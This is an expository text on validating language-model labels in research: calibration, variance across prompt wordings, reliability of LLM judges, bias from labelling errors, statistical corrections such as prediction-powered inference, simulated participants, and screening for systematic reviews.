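Many models can attach a confidence to each label, and a team could use it to decide which articles people should read. The confidence may be the probability that the model computes for the label, or a number that it writes when asked how sure it is. A model is well calibrated if it is right on 80% of the labels to which it gives 80% confidence. Expected calibration error sorts the labels into bins by confidence, usually ten of them, and averages the gaps:

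ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of labels in bin b and N is the total. Suppose 600 labels have an average confidence of 95% and are right 90% of the time, and the other 400 have an average confidence of 70% and are right 74% of the time. ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.046.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not make a model useful. If 30% of articles share their data, a model that answers "no" with 70% confidence for every article has an ECE of zero and a recall of zero.

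In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, published in May, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) measured accuracy, calibration and the effect of changing the prompt. They tested 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, none of them finetuned for the tasks tested. The main results come from ten models trained to follow instructions, and the calibration results from five of those ten. Each model answered 500 items from each of five benchmarks under five versions of the prompt. One version added worked examples and another, on the reasoning benchmarks, asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the versions differed in more than wording.

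The first problem was that an ECE is almost impossible to interpret without knowing how confidence was defined. Suppose a model gives the token "yes" a probability of 0.06 and "no" 0.02, with most of the rest on words such as "The" that could begin a sentence. Its confidence in "yes" is 6% if the researcher uses the raw probability and 75% if the researcher normalizes it, dividing by the total for the two permitted labels. Across the audit, switching between these definitions of confidence changed ECE by 0.149 on average. For Mistral-7B on one version of a sentiment task, ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalized ones.

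Written confidence was worse calibrated than the label probabilities on hard questions. On MMLU-Pro, where each question has ten answer options, the five models were right 16–29% of the time, and their written confidence averaged 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. On the four easier benchmarks, written confidence was not consistently worse. Some models also failed to write a usable number. Under one version of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence on only 0.2% of the sentiment items, so an average over those items would cover almost none of its answers.

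The audit also contains an example of the crude scoring that Hua and colleagues criticised. On ARC-Challenge, asking models to reason before answering appeared to cut average accuracy from 80% to 14%. The scoring program read the first character of each response, but the responses now began with words such as "Let" or "First". When Karmakar and Chatterjee had the models end the same responses with one permitted letter, accuracy returned to 81%.

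Model size was a poor predictor of stability across prompts. On the sentiment task, the gap between the best and worst of four prompt versions was 8 points for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, and 50 points for Mistral-7B, which has 7.2 billion. The correlation between size and this gap ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the benchmarks and was never statistically significant. However, ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. In the one family Choi tested, Qwen3, larger starting models were steadier. A team choosing between two small models should measure the stability of both.

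For the data-sharing model, the better confidence measure is the probability of yes divided by the combined probability of yes and no. The team can check this measure's calibration on the 1,000 coded articles, separately for journals with and without a data policy.

### Splitting the variance of an estimate

The measures so far compare labels, but most studies publish an average, such as the percentage of articles that share data. The team therefore needs to know how much that average would change if they had sampled other articles or worded the instruction differently. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapts a method from educational testing to estimate this.

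The method treats each output as a sum of parts: the overall average, an effect of the item, an effect of the wording, an effect of the model, interactions between these, and a remainder. An interaction between item and wording means that a wording changes the answer on some articles and leaves others alone. The researcher runs every wording on every item, with several models if the choice of model is open, and a statistical program estimates the variance of each part. For one model, with N items, V wordings and a single run of each combination, the variance of the average is

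Var = σ²_item / N + σ²_wording / V + σ²_item×wording / (N × V) + σ²_residual / (N × V)

The second term does not contain N, so coding more articles cannot shrink it.

Suppose the four variances are 0.15 for items, 0.0004 for wording, 0.02 for their interaction and 0.03 for the remainder. A wording variance of 0.0004 means that the percentage of articles labelled yes typically changes by about two points from one wording to another. The table gives each term in millionths, and the standard error is the square root of their sum.

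| Design | Items | Wording | Interaction | Remainder | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one wording | 150 | 400 | 20 | 30 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 items, one wording | 15 | 400 | 2 | 3 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 items, five wordings | 150 | 80 | 4 | 6 | 0.015 |

Using ten times as many items barely reduces the standard error, while using five wordings cuts it by more than a third with half as many outputs as the second design. Wording accounts for only 0.2% of the variance of a single label but two thirds of the variance of the average in the first design. A reader who sees only the single-label figure could easily conclude that wording doesn't matter.

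The usual standard error, the square root of the variance among the labels divided by their number, omits variation from question wording. With 1,000 labels it is 0.014, compared with 0.024 when wording is included. With 10,000 items it is 0.0045 compared with 0.020, so the understatement grows with the dataset.

In Messing's safety application, three general models judged whether 141 answers from commercial chatbots were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and judges' disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Wording alone contributed less than 0.5%, but its interaction with the judge contributed 12.4%, because the same wording shifted the judges' ratings by different amounts. Across this application and a second one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small.

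Using three judges and three wordings in the safety application would halve the standard error but require nine times as many judgments. Adding two more wordings and eight repeats of each combination would raise that to 120 times the original number and reduce the error by only another 5%. Repeats add almost no precision here, as Reiter and colleagues also found with hate speech.

These pipelines used general models through online services, so their percentages do not apply to finetuned task models, but the calculation can be set up the same way. The data-sharing team has no panel of judges, but it could have trained its model with other seeds or from another starting model, and those copies can take the judges' place. If the model is a classifier that takes no instruction, the wording terms drop out, leaving the seed terms.

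The result also depends on which wordings the researcher includes. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, wording explained 2.7% of the variance. Messing had excluded a fifth wording because it did not ask for a single letter, and many answers were cut off before giving one. Including it and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. With only four or five wordings, any estimate of their variance is very rough, as with instruction sensitivity.

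A similar limit appears when language models grade competing systems. Anand shows that the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variance that reflects real differences between systems, cannot exceed

σ²_system / (σ²_system + σ²_system×judge)

with a single judge, however many items the judge grades. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, this ceiling was 0.798 for current judges using a general scale from 0 to 5. Reaching 0.8 took five judges. When the judges only had to say which of two answers was better, the ceiling rose to 0.986 in a small test of 11 systems, although an answer shown first then won 8.6 percentage points more often than the same system's answer shown second. Changing the question did more for reliability than adding items ever could.

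Like a majority vote, variance decomposition cannot detect an error that every wording and every copy makes.

### Item response models of judges

Item response theory comes from examinations, where it separates the ability of the candidates from the difficulty of the questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use it to separate the quality of a text from the behaviour of the prompt that rates it. (This is a different Choi from the one who finetuned the Qwen3 models.) The chance that prompt p gives text j a rating of at least k is

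P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_p × (θ_j − b_pk)))

Here θ_j is the estimated quality of text j, which is the same for every prompt. The threshold b_pk is the quality at which prompt p yields a rating of k or higher half of the time, and a_p measures how sharply that prompt's ratings separate good texts from bad ones.

Choi and colleagues calculate two measures from the fitted model. Marginal reliability is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. They accept values above 0.7. For prompt consistency, they calculate how much quality varies among texts with the same rating, using an original prompt and three versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They accept the result if its standard deviation across the four prompts is below 10% of its average, though four prompts give only a rough estimate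 of that standard deviation.

Seven general models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, rated summaries, dialogues, chatbot answers and images. On images, marginal reliability was excellent (0.80 to 0.96), so the ratings were consistent enough to give precise estimates. But trivial edits to the prompt changed the ratings, and the variation between prompts was 16% to 132% of the average. The ratings were also almost uncorrelated with human ratings of the same images, so they had almost no validity even when marginal reliability was above 0.9.

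A low reliability value can also mislead. All seven models rated whether replies in a dialogue were understandable, yes or no, and their marginal reliabilities were between 0.34 and 0.53. When every model does badly on one question, the cause is more likely to be the two-point scale or a lack of variety among the replies than the models themselves. Finetuned models that answer yes or no have the same limitation, and recall and specificity are easier to interpret for them.

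### Consistency, correctness or neither

| Measure | What the researcher compares | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement when one answer is rare | Any two sets of labels | Often neither |
| Kappa or alpha | Runs, wordings or seeds of one model | Consistency |
| Kappa or alpha | Two human coders | Consistency of the coders |
| Kappa or alpha | Model and reference labels | Correctness, if the reference labels are right |
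| Recall and specificity | Model and reference labels | Correctness, if the reference labels are right |
| Prompt stability score | Runs or wordings of one model | Consistency |
| Annotator replacement test | Model and person, each against other people | Correctness, apart from errors the model shares with people |
| Stated confidence | Nothing | Neither |
| Calibration error | Confidence and accuracy | Neither, but it shows whether the confidence is usable |
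| Variance decomposition | Items, wordings, models and repeats | Consistency of the published average |
| Marginal reliability | Ratings of the same texts under several prompts | Consistency |

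## From labelling errors to wrong research conclusions

Suppose the data-sharing team has now run its model on all 40,000 articles. In truth, 30% of articles share their data in both groups of journals, so a data policy makes no difference. The model's specificity is 0.95 in both groups. Its recall is 0.90 for journals with a policy but 0.75 for journals without one, because many of their articles are bad scans. If π is the true share of articles that share data, the share that the model labels yes is

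p = recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

For journals with a policy, p is 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70, or 30.5%, and for journals without one it is 26.0%. The team therefore finds a gap of 4.5 percentage points that doesn't exist, even though the model's overall accuracy is 91%. With 20,000 articles in each group, the standard error of the gap is 0.45 points, so the false gap is ten standard errors wide, too large to attribute to chance.

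Labelling more articles would make the false finding look stronger, because the standard error would shrink while the gap stayed the same. Rewording the instruction wouldn't reveal the problem if the model misses the same badly scanned statements under every wording. A less accurate model could have correctly found no gap between the groups. With a recall of 0.75 in both, accuracy would fall to 89%, but the model would report 26.0% for each.

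The same errors can also hide a real difference. If 36.4% of articles in journals without a policy shared their data, the model's labels would give a sharing rate of 30.5% for both groups.

### The rule behind the false gap

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, state the general rule. Define the error on each text as the model's label minus the label that the researcher would accept after careful reading. If a researcher regresses the model's labels on other variables, then on average

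estimated coefficient = true coefficient + coefficient from regressing the errors on the same variables

With two groups, the second term is the difference between their average errors. For journals with a policy, false yes answers add 3.5 points and missed cases subtract 3.0, so the average error is +0.5 points. For journals without a policy, false yes answers also add 3.5 points but missed cases subtract 7.5, so the average error is −4.0 points. The difference is the false gap of 4.5 points.

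Accuracy isn't part of this rule, though it limits how large the bias can be. Even a small bias is enough to mislead when the dataset is large. Suppose the model is right on 98% of all articles, and every error is a missed case in a journal without a policy. The measured rate for those journals then falls by four percentage points, and the false gap is still almost nine standard errors wide.

A model can distort a comparison between two groups even when its error rates are the same in both. If the true rates are 40% and 20%, and the model has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in each group, the measured rates are 39% and 22%. The measured gap is 17 points instead of 20 because the same error rates apply to different numbers of true cases.

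The bias takes another form when the model's label is the explanatory variable. Suppose the team asks whether articles that share data get more citations, and the true difference is ten citations. With a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, 88.5% of the articles labelled yes really share data, as do 4.3% of those labelled no. If the errors are unrelated to citations, the team will find a difference of about 8.4. If the model misses data statements more often in little-cited journals, the estimated difference can move in either direction.

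Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found that scoring errors produced a false gap between prompts. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer judged whether each answer made an unfounded claim. The scorer's overall F1 was 0.916, but its false-positive rate was 2.6% under one version of the prompt and 33.3% under another. With 48 answers per version, the differences between versions were not statistically significant. A further test compared two follow-up prompts on 300 matched cases. Using the scorer's labels, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unfounded claims by 9.3 points over a neutral request to reconsider. Using reference labels, the rise was 2.3 points and could have been zero. The reference labels came from another language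 model, Mistral Large 3, so they may also contain errors.

Different models make different errors, so the estimate also depends on which model the researcher picks (*Benchmark Illusion*, 2026). Ludwig and colleagues tested this by having five models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5-mini, label news headlines about companies as good, bad or neutral news under nine prompts. They then related the labels to stock returns. The estimated relationship changed in size, significance and even direction across combinations of model and prompt.

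### How often conclusions change in practice

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors lead to a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 coding tasks from 21 datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. They tested each hypothesis once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference that the human labels did not, did not show one that the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

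| Labels from | False difference, when people found none | Missed difference, when people found one | Reversed difference, when people found one | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 35% | 8% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns. It gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so 31% is not an estimate of the share of published findings that are wrong, which also depends on how often researchers test differences that exist. The smallest models have about the same overall risk as random guessing, but they create false differences three times as often.

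The definition of a wrong conclusion makes some of these figures look worse than they are. If human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and model labels give 0.051, the conclusion counts as wrong even though the results are nearly the same. The risk of a false difference was close to 70% when the p-value from human labels was near 0.05. But borderline results explain only part of the total, because errors were also common far from that threshold. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size was within 10% of the correct one in only 2.7% of cases.

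More accurate labels generally led to fewer wrong conclusions, but on one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 and still had a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. Agreement among the human coders didn't predict the risk. Models that passed the annotator replacement test of Calderon and colleagues could still lead to wrong conclusions, which is unsurprising because that test doesn't measure whether errors differ between the groups in a study.

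None of the 18 models was finetuned on these tasks. They were general instruction-tuned models, and the strongest were GPT-4o and open models with up to 72 billion weights. The figures therefore don't measure the risk for a finetuned classifier or for the strongest models of December 2026, both of which may well make fewer errors. But Ludwig and colleagues' rule applies to labels from any source, and Baumann and colleagues expect the same risks in models trained for one task, although researchers then have fewer choices to make.

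### How a researcher can choose a result

Baumann and colleagues also counted how often at least one combination of model and prompt led to each kind of wrong conclusion. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, some combination produced a significant one. Where there was a real difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, some combination created a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hid a real one in 68.1%. A dishonest researcher could therefore usually find labels that support a preferred result, and an honest one could do so by accident after trying several prompts and keeping the one that seemed to work.

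The same study found that prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance in risk, but that figure measures only whether some kinds of prompt lead to wrong conclusions more often than others on average. Suppose a researcher has ten wordings and 100 comparisons with no real difference, and each wording produces a false difference in a different ten comparisons. All the wordings then have the same 10% risk, so wording explains none of the variance, but for any of the 100 comparisons the researcher can find a wording that produces a false difference.

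The 1% figure also doesn't cover every effect of wording. The regression behind it explained only 15.4% of the variance, and it included whether a prompt contained examples and how detailed it was, but not its exact words. The counts of possible wrong conclusions combine changes of wording with changes of model, so they don't show how many wrong conclusions a researcher could reach just by rewording the instruction for one model.

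Even with a finetuned classifier that takes no instruction, researchers can choose which labels to use. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Khan and Misri, changing the seed altered between 5% and 10% of labels, so a team that trains ten copies with different seeds has ten sets of labels to choose from. Registering the model, instruction and seed in advance removes that choice, as does reporting the finding under every version the team tried.

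### Correcting with measured error rates

The team can correct the false gap with the 500 articles per group that people have coded. The simplest method solves the first equation of this section for π:

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for labels from language models. The formula gives 30% both for journals with a policy, (0.305 − 0.05) / 0.85, and for journals without one, (0.26 − 0.05) / 0.70.

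The team must correct each group's rate using that group's own error rates. If it pools the groups, recall is 0.825, and the corrected rates are 32.9% and 27.1%. The false gap would then grow from 4.5 points before correction to 5.8 points after it, so correcting with pooled error rates can be worse than not correcting.

Recall and specificity are estimates, so their uncertainty carries over into the result. With about 150 true cases and 350 non-cases per group, the 95% interval for the corrected gap is about ±4.7 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that weak models greatly increase this uncertainty, because the formula divides by recall + specificity − 1. With a recall of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.60, the divisor would be 0.15, and a one-point error in p would become an error of almost seven points in π. Small validation samples are just as harmful.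 When Crayton applied the correction with 48 answers per prompt, the interval for one difference ran from −14.6 to 19.7 points.

The error rates also have to be accurate for the texts the team applies them to. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that the formula removes all the bias when the rates are known, but gives a wrong answer if the researcher measured them on a convenience sample and the errors depend on the kind of item. If the data-sharing team had measured recall only on clean text, it would have used 0.90 for both groups and found a false gap of 5.3 points.

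Researchers often have to assume that error rates measured on a small sample hold across a much larger collection. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 had a recall of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The study used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs, and it lists as a limitation the assumption that the rates stay constant.

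### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average directly, without estimating recall or specificity. In the form given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate for one group is

λ × (average model label on the uncoded articles) + average of (human label − λ × model label) on the coded articles

With λ set to 1, the method takes the model's rate for the whole group and subtracts the model's average error on the coded articles. Suppose the 500 coded articles match their group exactly. For journals without a policy, people label 150 of them yes and the model labels 130 yes, so the model's average error is −4 points. Subtracting that error from the model's rate of 26.0% gives a corrected rate of 30.0%. For journals with a policy, the model's rate is 30.5% and its average error is +0.5 points, so the corrected rate is also 30.0%.

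In practice the coded articles won't match the group exactly, so the corrected gap will vary from sample to sample. The variance for one group is approximately

Var(human label − model label) / n + Var(model label) / N

where n is the number of coded articles and N the number of uncoded ones. Because N is 19,500, almost all the uncertainty comes from the first term. In 95% of samples, the corrected gap lies within about 3.8 points of zero. With human labels alone, it would lie within 5.7 points of zero, and people would need to code about 1,140 articles in each group instead of 500 to match the corrected estimate.

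The weight λ determines how much the estimate relies on the model. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. For any fixed λ, the estimate stays unbiased even if the model is badly biased, because the second term subtracts, on average, whatever the first term adds. The best λ is higher when the model's labels track the human ones more closely. Here it is 0.82 for journals with a policy and 0.74 for those without, and using these values narrows the range for the gap to about 3.5 points either way.

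*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that using a model's labels reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the two sets of labels. In the data-sharing case, R² is 0.72 for journals with a policy and 0.53 for journals without one, so the model reduces the human coding needed by more than half in each group.

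Ludwig and colleagues describe an equally simple version for regressions with several variables. The researcher regresses the model's labels on the variables, regresses the model's errors on the same variables in the validation sample, and subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first. They tested this on descriptions of bills in the US Congress that trained people had sorted by topic. Each simulation used 5,000 bills, 250 of them with human labels. The corrected estimates were almost unbiased under every model and prompt, and their 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. In many cases, the uncorrected intervals missed it far more frequently.

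Correction also gives researchers less reason to search for a prompt that produces the result they want, because the corrected estimates are all of the same quantity, whichever prompt is used. These estimates still differ by chance, so a researcher could pick the one they like best.

### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a more flexible correction. In one of their simulations, labels with 90% accuracy gave 95% intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their method, design-based supervised learning, first uses the human labels to train a second, smaller model. This model predicts the human label from the language model's label and anything else known about the text, such as whether it is a scan. Every text then gets a corrected value

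Ỹ = g + (R / q) × (Y − g)

Here g is the prediction, Y is the human label, R is 1 if people coded the text and 0 if they didn't, and q is the text's probability of being chosen for coding. The predictions for each part of the data come from a model trained on the other parts, to avoid overfitting.

Suppose an article had a 2.5% chance of selection and a prediction of 0.10. Its corrected value is 0.10 if people didn't code it, and 0.10 + 40 × 0.90, or 36.1, if they coded it yes. A value of 36.1 makes no sense as a label for one article, but the corrected values are right on average. Because R equals q on average, the average of Ỹ over all the samples the team might have drawn is g + (Y − g), which is Y. A bad prediction therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The researcher then uses Ỹ as the outcome in the planned regression.

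This approach lets the team code a larger share of some kinds of article. It could give scans a 5% chance of selection and clean articles a 2% chance, and dividing by q would correct for the difference. Egami and colleagues require only that the researcher knows each article's chance of selection and that none is zero. The method fails if the team picks articles by hand because they look difficult, or if it applies this year's correction to next year's articles, which had no chance of selection.

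A team can also choose which texts to code as it goes along. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) give texts a higher chance of selection when the human label is hard to predict. On a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, their method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten points wide, against about 1,100 for the best alternative. Its intervals also remain valid if the researcher checks the result repeatedly and stops when it is precise enough. With ordinary intervals, a team that codes batch after batch until the gap becomes significant will report too many false gaps.

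Neither correction is better in every case. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that design-based supervised learning usually used expert labels more efficiently than prediction-powered inference. But on one misinformation dataset, the same method did worse at every sample size, and the researchers could not find a property of the data that would have predicted this.

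### Is correction worth the loss of power?

Baumann and colleagues are sceptical about correction. They found that it brought the rate of false differences down towards the intended 5%, but raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction. With 1,000 human labels, using only the human labels gave the best balance between false and missed differences, with an overall risk of about 20%. They still recommend one corrected method as an option when false differences are the main concern.

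The 60-point figure is a poor argument against correction, because uncorrected labels only appear to have more power. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. In the data-sharing case, that is 1.3 points for the uncorrected labels, but they produce an estimated gap of 4.5 points even when the true gap is zero. The detectable gap is 5.4 points for the corrected estimate and 8.1 points for human labels alone. It is therefore more useful to compare correction with using the same human labels without the model.

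The studies disagree on that question. In Ludwig and colleagues' simulations with bills, the corrected estimates always had a smaller average error than estimates from human labels alone. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) compared several methods on news sentences, online comments and reports of protest events. It used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B without finetuning, and asked each model to write a probability for every category. The table gives the typical error of the regression coefficients for Qwen3-32B, in percentage points.

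| Method | News opinion | Hate speech | Protest events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 12.35 | 5.23 | 5.19 |
| Model labels, no correction | 12.27 | 3.26 | 3.41 |
| Correction with λ = 1, model labels | 12.40 | 6.25 | 5.40 |
| Correction with λ = 1, model probabilities | 9.82 | 5.62 | 4.53 |
| Design-based supervised learning, model probabilities | 11.30 | 4.78 | 4.30 |

Design-based supervised learning with probabilities beat human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset. But correction with λ = 1 and plain labels did slightly or clearly worse than human labels alone for all three models on hate speech and protest events. A team's choice of correction method can therefore determine which side of the dispute its results support.

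An untuned correction is especially risky for rare categories. Suppose only 5% of articles have some feature, and the model finds it with a recall of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.95. The model is 94% accurate, but its errors vary more from article to article than the human labels do. Without tuning (λ = 1), the confidence interval is about 13% wider than with human labels alone. With the best λ, about 0.42, it is about 16% narrower. A well-chosen λ can keep the variance from exceeding that of human labels alone, but the researcher has to estimate λ from the same few human labels, so this is less certain in small samples.

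Even a tuned correction may help little when the model is weak. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that it brought only a marginal improvement when the model's preferences correlated weakly with people's. A new method that first identifies the comparisons on which the model tends to agree with people did significantly better. Baumann and colleagues' tasks included many rare categories and some collections of only a few hundred texts, which leave few uncoded texts for the model to code. These features probably explain part of their less favourable results, although their study does not separate the causes.

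For the data-sharing team, correction is clearly worthwhile because the model is fairly accurate, the feature is common and 39,000 articles remain uncoded. A team with a rare category, a weak model or a small collection should compare the interval it expects from correction with the one from human labels alone. If correction would narrow the interval only slightly, the team would do better to code more texts.

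The table also shows that uncorrected labels sometimes have the smallest error. On hate speech and protest events, Qwen3-32B's bias was smaller than the random error that comes from using a few hundred human labels. But a team can find this out only by collecting human labels, and the usual interval around an uncorrected estimate does not account for bias.

### Keeping probabilities and checking the human labels

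Wang and Li's results give a practical reason to save the model's probabilities. A yes at 51% and a yes at 99% become the same label, although people are more likely to agree with the second. Using probabilities instead of labels reduced the error by 3.4–20.8% in the correction with λ = 1 and by 0.6–4.1% in design-based supervised learning. Without correction, probabilities helped in only five of nine comparisons, so they don't remove the need for human labels. The general models in these tests wrote out their probabilities as numbers. The data-sharing model can instead supply the probability it computes for yes, which may be more or less informative.

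All these corrections rely on the human labels being correct. Suppose the coders also struggle with bad scans and miss 10% of the data statements in journals without a policy. The corrected rate for those journals will then be about 27% instead of 30%, and the team will report a false gap of three points. Having the coders read more articles will not remove this gap.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, add a second correction for this problem. Ordinary coders label the whole validation sample, and an expert settles a random part of it. The expert should see most of the disagreements between coders, but some agreements as well, each with a known probability. The method first corrects the coders' labels:

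M = m + (V / r) × (A − m)

Here A is the expert's answer, m is a prediction of A from the coders' labels and other information, V is 1 if the expert read the article and 0 if not, and r is the probability that the expert would read it. M replaces the human label Y in the formula for Ỹ.

In simulations and on Wikipedia comments, the correction reduced the error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert's answers, when the ordinary labels contained useful information. The correction treats the expert's answers as true, so it reproduces any mistakes in them.

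### When simulated participants count as evidence about people

The same reasoning applies when a model predicts how people would answer a survey or behave in an experiment. The prediction replaces the model's label, and a real person's answer replaces the human label. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe a common practice they call validate-then-simulate. Researchers show that a model reproduces some known human results, and then use its answers in place of people's in a related study.

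A good match with earlier studies is weak support for this. Hullman and colleagues cite Cui and others, who compared simulated participants with the human results of 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If one model had both rates, a significant simulated result would be almost no evidence about whether the human effect was significant. Simulated answers also tend to vary less than human ones. If their standard deviation is half as large, the same raw difference becomes twice as large when standardised.

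Hullman and colleagues, following Ludwig and colleagues, set out two conditions for replacing human answers with simulated ones without correction. First, the researcher must rule out that the model learned, during training, the studies used to validate it. Published experiments are easy to find online, and memorisation is a realistic concern. When GPT-4o was given the first half of each of 10,000 congressional bill descriptions, it completed 344 of them word for word. Telling it to ignore later information reduced this only to 330.

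The second condition is that replacing people with the model must not change the averages that define the result. In an experiment with two groups, the model's average error has to be the same in both. A researcher could confirm this only by asking people, and would then no longer need to rely on the simulation alone.

This requirement still applies to models finetuned on human behaviour. Binz and colleagues say their finetuned model, Centaur, can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Hullman and colleagues accept that finetuning can bring a model's answers closer to people's, but point out that this doesn't guarantee anything about the error in a new comparison.

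Simulated participants can contribute to evidence about people when the study also includes a random sample of real participants from the population of interest. The researcher then corrects the simulated result with prediction-powered inference or a similar method. In the earlier split-ballot example, the model understated the effect of a wording change by 13 points. The researcher would measure that error among the real respondents and remove it.

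But the gain in precision may be small. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) used a language model to predict how each of more than 2,000 survey respondents answered 68 questions. The best weight λ was zero for some questions and as high as 0.72 for others. Even with a method that directed human answers to the questions where they helped most, the researchers needed at most 6.9% fewer human answers than they would have needed in a survey of people alone.

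A correction benefits from predictions that track differences between people. A model can match the overall distribution of answers without tracking those differences, and the best weight for its predictions in the correction is then zero. Teams that finetune a model to match survey percentages should therefore check how well its predictions correlate with individual answers, or with differences between groups, before they rely on a smaller survey.

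Researchers can also measure how well a model predicts people's behaviour across a limited set of experiments. They list every version they care about, such as all 60 combinations of three group sizes, four budgets and five rules in a cooperation game. They then run a random sample of these versions with people and compare the results with the model's predictions. Because the sample is random, the measured accuracy applies to the whole list, within its margin of error, even if the model had memorised some versions. It doesn't apply to versions outside the list, such as a game with a new kind of rule.

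Simulations are still useful for planning when there is no human data. A researcher can use them to find confusing instructions, compare designs or decide which of 20 hypotheses to test first, and then run the chosen study with people. This is harder when the simulated people lived in the past or belong to groups that researchers can't reach. Researchers can't survey those people to check the simulated answers for errors, so the answers can suggest a hypothesis about them but can't confirm it.

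## Judging models that screen papers and extract data for systematic reviews

A systematic review collects all the studies that bear on one question, under rules that the reviewers set beforehand. In medicine, a review typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*. Statistical correction works on averages over thousands of texts, but a review usually ends with far fewer studies, and one wrong answer from a model can change the review's conclusion. Wang and colleagues built LEADS, the finetuned Mistral-7B, from reviews that included about 21 studies each.

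### What an error costs at each step

The reviewers write down their question and eligibility criteria, search several databases, and read the titles and abstracts of everything the search returns. They read the promising papers in full, copy out the data they need from those that qualify, judge how well each study was done, and combine the results.

| Step | Error | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
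| Search | The query misses an eligible study | Screening can't recover it |
| Title and abstract screening | The screener rejects an eligible study | Usually nobody looks at it again |
| Title and abstract screening | The screener keeps an ineligible study | Someone reads one more paper in full |
| Full-text screening | The reader admits an ineligible study | Its numbers enter the result |
| Extraction | A value is missing | The gap is visible, but the study may drop out of the analysis |
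| Extraction | A value is wrong | It enters the result unless someone compares it with the paper |

Losses compound across the steps. If the search finds 90% of the eligible studies and each of the two screening rounds keeps 95% of the eligible studies that reach it, the review includes only about 81% of all eligible studies.

The search can easily be the weakest step, and even perfect screening can't recover papers it missed. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked AI tools to find 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, found 42 of them on the open web and 82 after a researcher logged in to a university library. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, went from 15 to 79. LEADS can also write search queries. A single query found 25% of a review's publications on average,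 and ten combined found over 70%.

### Measuring a screening model

Suppose a search returns 2,000 citations, of which 20 are eligible. As in the earlier screening example, accuracy is useless here, because a model that rejects everything scores 99%. Screening models often rank the citations instead of accepting or rejecting them, and people read from the top. Recall at a fixed workload is then

recall in the top K = eligible studies among the first K citations / all eligible studies

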